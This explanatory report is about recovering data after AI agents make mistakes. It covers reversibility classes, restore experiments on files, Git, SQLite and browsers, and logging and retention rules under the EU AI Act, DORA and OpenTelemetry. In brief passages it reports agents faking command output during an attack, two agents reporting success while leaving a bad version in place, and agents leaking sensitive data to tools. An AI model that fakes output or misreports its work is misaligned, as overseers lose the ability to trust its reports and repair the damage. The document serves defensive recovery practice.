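Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- A version history, or a copy made before the change, contains the earlier state in full.
- Whoever restores it already has permission to write it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first of these conditions. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address and the log contains the old one. A support worker who can read the log may have no right to edit customer records. If the company has already posted a bank card to the wrong address, correcting the record doesn't bring the card back. Many audit logs leave out old values, so they don't meet even the first condition.

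The conditions are part of a scale called Reversibility Classes, which describes what happens if a tool call succeeds as requested:

- **R0, no effect:** the call changes nothing outside the agent, such as when it reads a file.
- **R1, restorable:** all three conditions hold.
- **R2, compensable:** a known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost.
- **R3, hard to recover:** the repair needs another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort. Changes to access rights and credentials also belong here.
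- **R4, irreversible:** the call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can take back or compensate for.

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Overwriting a private file is R4 if there is no copy of the old contents, but it can be R1 if the system confirms that it has saved a copy first.

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools that agents can call through MCP. Sufi then reviewed a selection and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Of the 31 tools with a draft class of R1, one kept it. These figures are not an error rate, because Sufi was assessing the pair's own scheme and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Some disagreements were also about scope, such as whether to count people who might have seen the change. Still, the disagreements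 give anyone planning a recovery a reason to test the label "restorable" before relying on it.

### When someone has edited the file since

The file experiment used four short text files, with either plain ASCII or wider Unicode characters and either Unix or Windows line endings. Waghmare and Sufi tested each file in four scenarios with three recovery procedures, which gave 48 observations. The table shows the three scenarios in which the agent's edit went ahead. Within each cell, the result was the same for all four files.

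| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edits a separate paragraph | Erases their edit | Refuses | Removes the agent's edit and keeps theirs |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases their edit | Refuses | Refuses |

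In the other 12 observations, the system could not save a copy of the file first, so it blocked the agent's edit.

Restoring the whole file brought back the original bytes every time, so a test that checked only for those bytes would give it a perfect score. But it also erased a later edit in all eight observations that included one. The second procedure applies the check from the shop's price example to a whole file. It never erased anyone's work, but in the same eight observations it left the agent's mistake for a person to deal with.

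The results can't predict how often these procedures would succeed in real work. Waghmare and Sufi invented the files and chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. Each later edit was also complete before the restore began. In practice, a colleague might save the file between the check and the restore, and would lose that edit.

### One merge, line by line

Suppose a library keeps a two-paragraph notice in a text file. An agent changes the opening time by mistake, and a librarian later moves story time to another day.

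| Before the agent's edit | After the agent's edit | Current file | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opens at 9. | The library opens at 10. | The library opens at 10. | The library opens at 9. |
| Story time is on Tuesday. | Story time is on Tuesday. | Story time is on Thursday. | Story time is on Thursday. |

The merge program works like the comparison of customer records in the PocketOS example, but it starts from the agent's version because both the undo and the librarian's edit do. Only the undo changes the first paragraph of that version, so the program restores the old text there. Only the librarian changed the second paragraph, so the program keeps the new day.

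A person with only the before-image and the current file would see two differences and couldn't tell which one the agent made. They also need the agent's version, which they can often get from the session transcript. If they give the program the before-image as its starting point instead, it will treat the 10 as a wanted change and keep it.

Suppose the librarian had changed the first paragraph to "The library opens at 10 and closes at 6." All three versions of that line would differ, so the program would stop. The right text is probably "opens at 9 and closes at 6", but the librarian may have checked the opening time while adding the closing time, so someone has to ask the librarian.

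A merge can also finish without a conflict and still produce a wrong notice. If the librarian had written "Story time is on Thursday, when we open at 10" in the second paragraph, the merged notice would give two opening times. Program code has the same problem. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a line-by-line merge finds only conflicts in the text, and that the merged code may not even compile.

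Their main example shows how an error can remain in a copy after the original is fixed. A faulty software update had left several services on a computer cluster running a bad version. One agent was repairing them while another set up a trial copy of one service. The second agent read that service's version before the first agent had repaired it, so the trial copy got the bad version. Both agents reported success. They had written to different objects, so a merge program had no overlapping edits to find. A person undoing an agent's change should therefore search for other places that have copied the wrong value.

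### Git: an undo that depends on what else was happening

Waghmare and Sufi next ran six unmodified tools, three for Git and three for SQLite, a database that normally keeps its data in one file. They tested 16 scenarios with two sets of text each, for 32 observations. A complete repeat gave the same results. The two tools that only read data changed nothing.

The draft class for making a Git commit is R1, on the grounds that a soft reset can undo it. A soft reset moves the branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files or the staging area, which holds the changes the user has selected for the next commit. A soft reset did undo an ordinary commit.

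The soft reset did not fully undo the agent's commit when the user was partway through merging two branches. During a merge, Git keeps small marker files that identify the incoming commit and contain the planned message. The agent's commit finished the merge, so Git deleted these markers. The soft reset restored the branch position, staging area and files, but not the markers. A person who compared only the files would find nothing wrong, but their next commit would be an ordinary one with no link to the other branch, and Git could present the same changes again at a later merge. The agent's commit contains the IDs of both commits it joined, so the person should write down its ID before resetting.

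The reset also went wrong when a colleague had made another commit after the agent's. It moved the branch back one commit from the newest, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's there. The colleague's file was still on disk. In a second version of this test, a check stopped the undo because the agent's commit was no longer the newest. A person who has the ID of the agent's commit could use `git revert` instead, which adds a new commit that reverses the agent's and leaves later commits in the history. They would still have to decide how to resolve any overlapping edits.

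Clearing the staging area caused a smaller loss. If a user had staged one version of a file and then continued editing, adding the file back staged the newer version. The user kept their latest text but lost the selection they had prepared for the next commit.

### SQLite: matching the original state can mean losing a row

In the simplest scenario, deleting a table that an agent had created by mistake returned the database to its earlier state. When the table numbered its rows with SQLite's AUTOINCREMENT option, deleting it left behind an empty internal table called `sqlite_sequence`. The leftover table is unlikely to matter, but the restoration is not exact, so the draft class for creating tables is R2.

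The more serious problem arose when someone added a row to the new table before the undo. The undo deleted the table, including that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an automatic comparison with that state would have reported success.

The tool for updating rows commits each change before it returns. When Waghmare and Sufi tried SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command afterwards, there was no open transaction to reverse. They could repair the change only with values they had saved beforehand. For example, suppose an agent has changed library member 12's phone number from 555-0101 to 555-0199. A person can reverse this with:

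`UPDATE members SET phone = '555-0101' WHERE id = 12 AND phone = '555-0199';`

The final condition makes the same check on a single value. If the database reports one changed row, the command has restored the old number. If it reports zero, the command changed nothing, probably because someone has changed the number since. The person running the command has to read that count, because databases don't normally treat an update of zero rows as an error. In the experiment, reversals with such a condition restored the right row, kept later edits to other rows, and did nothing if someone had changed the same row again.

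### Drafts in a closed browser tab

Agents that use a web browser can also destroy text before it reaches any file or database, for instance by closing a tab with a half-written form. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in three browsers using short drafts, each with an early and a final version.

| How the page saved the draft | Visiting the page again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
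|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Empty | Final version | Empty |
| In temporary storage for that tab | Empty | Final version | Empty |
| On the computer after every change | Final version | Final version | Final version |
| On the computer after the first edit only | Early version | Final version | Early version |
| Not at all, in an editor with formatting | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Someone who finds that an agent has closed a tab should first try the browser's command for reopening it. Restarting Chromium or Firefox recovered only what the page had saved on the computer. The difference between Safari and the others may come from the test set-up, because Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its ordinary windows and the other two through automation software. An empty form doesn't prove that the text is gone from the disk, since they did not try forensic recovery.

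### What to capture for the person doing the repair

In these experiments, a saved copy of the old contents was often necessary but not always enough. The capture list below includes what else a person would have needed.

| What to capture | When | How a person uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The before-image, including surrounding state such as Git's merge markers | Before the change | To put back what was there |
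| The version the agent left, or at least its hash | Straight after the change | To see whether anyone has edited it since; a merge needs the full text |
| A version identifier, such as a commit ID or a row's version number | Before and after the change | To find the agent's change among later ones |
| Later writers, with the time of each change | From then on | To know whom to ask when edits overlap |
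| Permissions: who could read the data and who may restore it | Before the change | To find someone able to do the repair, and to judge who may have seen the data |
| Recipients of anything the agent sent or published | As it happens | To contact them about what no restore can reach |

The before-image has to be saved before the change is made, as in write-ahead logging. In CoAgent, every write must register its reversal before it runs. Developers then have to decide what happens if the capture fails. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that continues working if it can't write its log of file operations to disk. Its undo function relies mainly on a list in memory, so undo can still work during that session, but a crash could leave the user with neither list nor log. Waghmare and Sufi's test system instead blocked the edit when the capture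 failed. Blocking is worthwhile for a file that exists nowhere else, but it would be an annoyance for a temporary file the agent can easily recreate.

Captured permissions are for reference only, and nobody should restore them automatically, because an employee who had access last week may have left the company. More generally, Ding and colleagues warn that a correct rollback is not necessarily secure.

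The list of recipients has to include outside tools as well as people. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on 100 scenarios each. The agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. In more than 65% of scenarios, sensitive data reached a tool or a log but did not appear in the answer the user saw. Newer models may leak less, but someone tracing a leak still needs the inputs of each tool call because the final answer may not reveal the leak.

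### What capturing costs

Saving database rows before an agent changes them adds little time to its work. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a program between the agent and the database. For each change, the program saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows were affected, all in a single transaction, so no change can take effect unless the old rows are saved. In 50 database tasks, requests took 1.3 times as long, but the whole run took less than 0.3% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Also taking a snapshot of the agent's files and running programs after every request, and rolling everything back at the end, brought the total increase to 3%.

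The program rejects any request it can't make reversible. Its guarantee also depends on nobody else changing the data the agent works with. In a shared database, writing the saved rows back could erase later writes, just as restoring a whole file did. Each reversal would therefore need a check like the one on the phone number.

Copying a whole working environment takes more time and storage. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that two existing systems that save an entire virtual machine took 840 and 1,072 milliseconds per checkpoint. Files accounted for at most 11% of that time, and most of the rest was spent on the state of the running machine, which a person repairing damaged data rarely needs. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) held only the workspace files and the state visible to the agent, without running programs. They took an average of 4.4 seconds to create and 9.7 seconds to restore. Their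 average compressed size was about 14 MB, so an agent that made 200 a day would fill about 84 GB in 30 days. Copying only the files that changed would usually take much less space.

A company also has to decide how long to keep the copies. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 coding sessions from one Intel engineer's computer and found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another had written. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. Other people's habits will differ, but if an agent had damaged one of those files, the error could easily have gone unnoticed for over a week, and a copy kept for only a day or two would have been deleted by then.

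### Passwords and personal data in the copies

Khan and K S also found text resembling passwords or other credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 Intel sessions. The engineer's prompts accounted for only 44 of these, and the rest were messages and tool inputs that the agent had written, often repeating a secret it had already seen. The 208 clearest matches came from five different access tokens. Replacing five tokens is quick, but finding and cleaning every record that contains one takes much longer.

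Khan and K S's solution is a ledger that leaves out file contents, prompts and commands. It reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to 15.2 MB, contained none of the suspected credentials, and made altered entries detectable. It also records whether each edit succeeded. 40 of the 3,548 requested edits never did, and a person working from the requests alone might try to undo changes that had not happened. But the ledger has no before-images (copies of the data before each edit), so people can use it to identify what needs repair but not to restore the earlier contents.

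An organisation can keep both kinds of record under different rules. It could keep a ledger without contents for years and give many employees access to it. The before-images need encryption, an expiry date and a short list of people who can open them. The agent should have no access to them, since it could copy the passwords in them into another log.

Removing secrets from a before-image can make the restored copy unusable. If a program replaces the password in a settings file with "REDACTED", the restored file will contain that word and the application can't log in. The company can instead encrypt the whole file, or remove the password and keep it in a password manager. Even an intact copy may hold an outdated password, so someone should check the password before restarting the application.

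Copies also make it harder to honour a request to delete personal data. Ding and colleagues point out that a log that nobody can alter conflicts directly with such requests. An organisation can reduce the conflict by encrypting each person's captured data with a separate key and destroying that key when the person asks for deletion. It would also need a list of completed deletions, using customer numbers rather than names, so that whoever restores an older copy can delete the same records again.

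## What laws, standards and product defaults keep

Waghmare and Sufi chose what to save before they caused any damage, but most organisations keep whatever a law requires or a product stores by default. Those records often suit an auditor, who wants to know whether a system behaved acceptably and who was responsible for it. Someone repairing the damage also needs the data as it was before the failure, which the rules on AI logging mostly don't require organisations to keep.

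### The EU AI Act: six months of logs, no old data

The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. These include AI used in critical infrastructure, recruitment, education and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The rules would probably not have covered the coding agents that deleted Grigorev's and Crane's databases.

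According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page with the text of the law, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, which developed the system, to monitor it after release
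- helping the deployer, the organisation using the system, to monitor its operation

This modification is a change to the AI system, not to a customer's record. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. An investigator could use them to find out who confirmed a false match, but if the system had then overwritten a person's file, none of the required entries would supply the earlier version.

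The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. Neither duty covers before-images or restorable copies. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one possible way to make a high-risk system robust, but doesn't require them.

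None of these logging duties applies yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

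Engineers' interpretations of Article 12 add detail but do not call for keeping data from before an AI system changed it. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends versioning the datasets used to train and check the model, but not the business records the model later changes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what and who was overseeing it. Better records of delegation and oversight would help a responder find the person who gave an instruction, and that person may remember what the data looked like before.

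A company may keep logs that its staff can't retrieve. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, observes that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this means being able to supervise the system, not to restore a database.

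### Financial firms must be able to restore data

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes much closer to what a repair requires. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a firm must decide which data to back up and how often, based on how critical or confidential the data is, and must periodically test its restoration procedures. When it restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. A firm that kept its only backups in the same volume as its database, as PocketOS did at Railway, would struggle to comply.

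DORA also requires firms to reconcile recovered data after a restore, including data they reconstruct from outside parties, so that it is consistent between systems. Crane's customers had to do this with Stripe payments and calendar entries, though no rule required it.

For each business function, a firm sets a recovery point objective, which is the amount of recent work it can tolerate losing, measured in time. An objective of one hour requires a copy or log at least every hour. But DORA's article on backups sets no minimum retention period. Hourly copies that expire after a week protect well against a crashed server, but they won't help staff correct a wrong credit limit that a customer notices a month later.

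The accompanying technical standards, also on EUR-Lex, require firms to log access, network traffic, system operations and changes to systems. Firms must also protect the logs against tampering and deletion, detect logging failures and synchronise their clocks. Synchronised clocks would have saved the Hugging Face investigators much of their work, because they had to estimate when each action took place. Each firm sets its own retention period.

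The standards also require a fall-back procedure for every change to software, hardware or security settings, and the procedure must assign responsibility for recovering from a failed change. This rule would not normally apply to an agent that changes customers' credit limits through an ordinary banking application, because the agent is altering data rather than the system.

Suppose such an agent lowers the limits of 300 customers by mistake. The bank's backup contains everyone's old limit, but comparing it with the live database would show every limit that has changed since, including those that staff changed on purpose. To pick out the 300, the bank needs a log of the agent's updates that includes customer numbers. DORA requires firms to keep accessible records of activities before and during a disruption, but only when they activate their continuity and recovery plans, and it doesn't mention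 tool calls. If the agent also assesses creditworthiness, the AI Act will require an event log from December 2027, but neither law expressly requires the bank to record which row each logged action changed.

### What standard telemetry leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes a common vocabulary for monitoring data, so that different products can read the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what software should include in a span, the record of one operation, when it calls an AI model. The names of the operation and the provider are required, while token counts and the reason the output ended are recommended. The messages, which contain the arguments and results of tool calls, are "Opt-In", so they are not recorded unless somebody turns them on.

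If an agent asks to overwrite a file, the default record may contain only the model's name, the time and the token counts, for example 4,100 for input and 220 for output. Someone could use this record to check the bill, but it would not include the file's name.

OpenTelemetry leaves message contents out partly because they are likely to include personal data, as its documentation warns. One of its Python libraries lets a company record no contents, attach them to spans, store them as separate events, or do both. Separate events can go to a store with tighter access and a different expiry date. Software may also shorten the messages, so a company that relies on them for recovery should have its agent write a long file, then check that the full text appears in the record.

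Many monitoring systems also save only a sample of runs to reduce costs. A 10% sample is enough to estimate how often an agent fails, but if the system keeps or drops whole runs, there is a 90% chance that it has no record of the run that caused the damage. Systems should save every run in which an agent can change data.

TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reported in August 2026 that the conventions for naming log fields had moved to their own repository and were still in development. Older software is supposed to keep using the earlier version unless its user chooses the new one. A company can easily have logs in both versions, and a responder who searches for only one version's field names will miss part of what the agents did.

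White & Case notes that many of the technical standards for the AI Act are still in development. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was a draft in 2025. A company buying a product that follows the standard should still ask whether the product saves old values.

### Damage found on day 45

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), an article on a security blog, reports that OpenAI retains API data for 30 days by default, or zero days for customers with zero-retention terms. OpenAI holds these copies, and customers may be unable to retrieve them. Transcripts on the user's own computer can expire just as quickly. Anthropic's documentation has listed a 30-day default for Claude Code, which users can change with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting.

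An invented case shows how such periods affect a repair. A company uses an agent to manage job applications. On day 0 a recruiter asks it to close a vacancy that the company has filled. The agent also closes a vacancy that is still open, changes 40 applications to "Rejected" and replaces the reviewers' notes with a standard sentence. Some of the 40 had been at "Interview" and others at "Reserve". The software emails all the applicants, and on day 45 one of them phones to ask why the company cancelled her interview.

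In the table, the 30-day periods are the defaults above and the others are assumptions.

| Record | Kept for | What is left on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's copy of the model requests | 30 days | Nothing |
| Transcript on the recruiter's computer | 30 days | Nothing |
| Daily database backups | 35 days | Copies from day 10 onwards, all with the damage |
| Telemetry without contents | 90 days | The time of the run and the model's name |
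| Event log | Six months | The 40 application numbers and the new status |
| Monthly database archive | 90 days | A copy made 12 days before the damage |
| Sent emails | One year | The names of the 40 applicants |

The company cannot recover the old notes from any of its 35 daily backups. If the applicant had phoned on day 32, the transcript would already have expired, but the company would still have had a backup from the night before the mistake.

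The monthly archive makes most of the repair possible. Staff can load it into a separate database, find the 40 applications listed in the event log and copy back the old status and notes wherever the agent's text is still in place. Applications that arrived or changed in the 12 days before the mistake need another source, such as interview calendars or the reviewers' memories. Staff also have to contact the applicants, and restoring "Interview" in the database won't bring back the chance of a job if the company has since hired someone.

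A company can calculate how long damage can go unnoticed before its last good backup expires. If it makes a copy every *P* days and keeps each one for *R* days, the last good copy may be almost *P* days old when the damage happens, so it can expire as soon as *R* − *P* days later. For the daily backups this is 35 − 1 = 34 days. Monthly archives kept for 90 days give about 60 days and require storing far fewer copies, although the last good copy may be a month out of date. Keeping both lets the company restore data from within a day of a recent mistake or within a month of an older one. Even 60 days would have been too short for an error that went unnoticed as long as the Medicare access did.

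Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so from December 2027 this company may have to change its settings. A transcript is arguably a log that the system generates automatically and the company controls. If so, deleting it after 30 days would break the six-month rule. The provider's copy would not help the company comply, because the company doesn't control it.

### What incident-response guides tell people to collect

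Detailed advice on investigating agents is available. A guide from SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, lists six kinds of evidence. Applied to the 40 job applications, they would help as follows:

| Evidence in the guide | What it would contain here | Use in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The recruiter's request and anything the agent had read | May include some of the old notes |
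| Tools and capabilities | The agent's ability to change statuses and notes | Narrows down where to look for damage |
| Action log with decision trace | The 40 updates, with inputs and results | Provides the list of records to repair |
| Authority and delegation | Who started the run and which account it used | Shows which permissions to suspend |
| Outputs and downstream effects | The 40 emails and any programs that reacted to the new status | Shows whom to contact and what else to correct |
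| Configuration snapshot | The agent's settings at the time | Helps prevent a repeat |

SC Media's list doesn't include before-images or backups. The configuration snapshot on the list records the agent's setup, not the data the agent changed. The guide tells responders to assess whether each type of action is reversible, but by then it is too late to save the old values.

The attention to downstream effects is useful because one changed record can trigger other programs before anyone notices. If rejecting an applicant also deletes her uploaded documents a month later, staff who correct only her status won't have her CV when they interview her. SC Media also advises against requiring the model's internal reasoning as evidence, since most systems don't expose it. A decision trace showing what the agent had available, what it chose and what came back is enough to find where a run went wrong.

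The 2025 incident-response recommendations from NIST, the US standards agency, include checking that backups are intact before using them and that the restored systems are sound afterwards. They apply to all cyber incidents, so a team dealing with an agent failure would need both this advice and a list of agent evidence like SC Media's.

SC Media suggests that investigators take any agent credential in use and test whether the system can trace it to the responsible person within two minutes. Repairs could be tested in a similar way, by picking a record that an agent changed last month and asking the staff on duty to produce its previous value. They may discover that the backup has expired, or that the only person who can open it is away.

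### Storage that the agent cannot alter

An agent that damages data may also damage the record of what it did, on purpose or by accident. Darinor recommends an append-only store, where the harness can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. Reviewers read the store with a separate credential. The agent's tools should also have no access to the store, so a table in the database that the agent edits would not qualify.

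Storage locks such as S3's Object Lock can stop even the account's administrator from deleting log entries before their retention period ends. A hash chain helps detect changes by including in each entry the hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. An intruder who can rewrite all the later entries can also recalculate their hashes, so the company should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. A broken chain shows that someone has changed the log, but it can't restore the original entry.

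Neither method ensures that an entry is true when it is written. An append-only store would have preserved the command output that agents faked during the Hugging Face attack, so responders would still have needed a second record from a system outside the agents' control.

A protected log may also lack the data needed to restore a record. Darinor's proposed log entry has fields for the run, the context the model received, the tool and its arguments, the basis for the decision, the identity and permissions used, and the environment. The context is useful because it includes whatever the agent had read. For repairs, the entry would also need the location of the before-image (a copy of the record from before the change) and the record's version number after the change.

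### The case for keeping less

Every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Notes on rejected applicants may include comments on their health or family, which can't be replaced after a leak as a password can. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. According to White & Case, proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation, so companies can't yet count on looser rules.

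Record-keeping for accountability can raise worries about surveillance and meet with resistance, according to research by Chappidi and colleagues cited by Shi and DiFranzo. A transcript contains the employee's requests as well as the agent's actions. If staff think their manager reads every prompt, they may move to a personal account, leaving the company without a transcript.

If a company stores too much data, locked storage makes the mistake harder to correct, because the company can't remove an applicant's details until the lock expires. A ledger that leaves out contents, like the one Khan and K S built, is safer to lock than full transcripts.

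These are good reasons for a company to limit what it keeps, but not to keep nothing. Zero-retention terms with a model provider are often sensible, since they remove a copy that the customer may not be able to retrieve anyway. The customer's own transcript is then the only copy, so a company that accepts these terms should check how long its harness keeps transcripts. How long to keep before-images should depend on how long mistakes usually go unnoticed. People notice errors in a daily sales report within days, but could take a year to notice one in an annual pension statement.

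### The sources against the six questions

The table shows what a responder could expect if an organisation did only what each source requires or recommends. The DORA row includes DORA's technical standards.

| Source | What did the agent do? | What was there before? | What has changed since? | What left the system? | Which copies survive? | Who can restore them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No | No | Not specifically | Logs for six months; no backups | Trained overseers, not necessarily able to restore |
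| DORA | System events, not tool calls | Data as of the last good backup | Partly, through change logs and reconciliation | Partly, through network logs | Tested backups, with no minimum retention | Documented procedures and assigned roles |
| OpenTelemetry, default | Type and time of each operation | No | No | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenTelemetry, contents on | Tool calls and results | Only what the agent read | No | What the agent sent through its tools | Not covered | Not covered |
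| OpenAI API default | Model requests, for 30 days | Only what the agent read | No | Inputs to tools, for 30 days | The provider's copy only | The provider, if anyone |
| SC Media | Full action log | Only what the agent read | Effects on other programs | Outputs and where they went | Not on the evidence list | The agent's authority, not the responder's |
| Darinor | Tool calls in a protected log | Only what the agent read | No | Inputs to tools | Protected logs; no backups | Reviewers can read the log; restoring is not covered |
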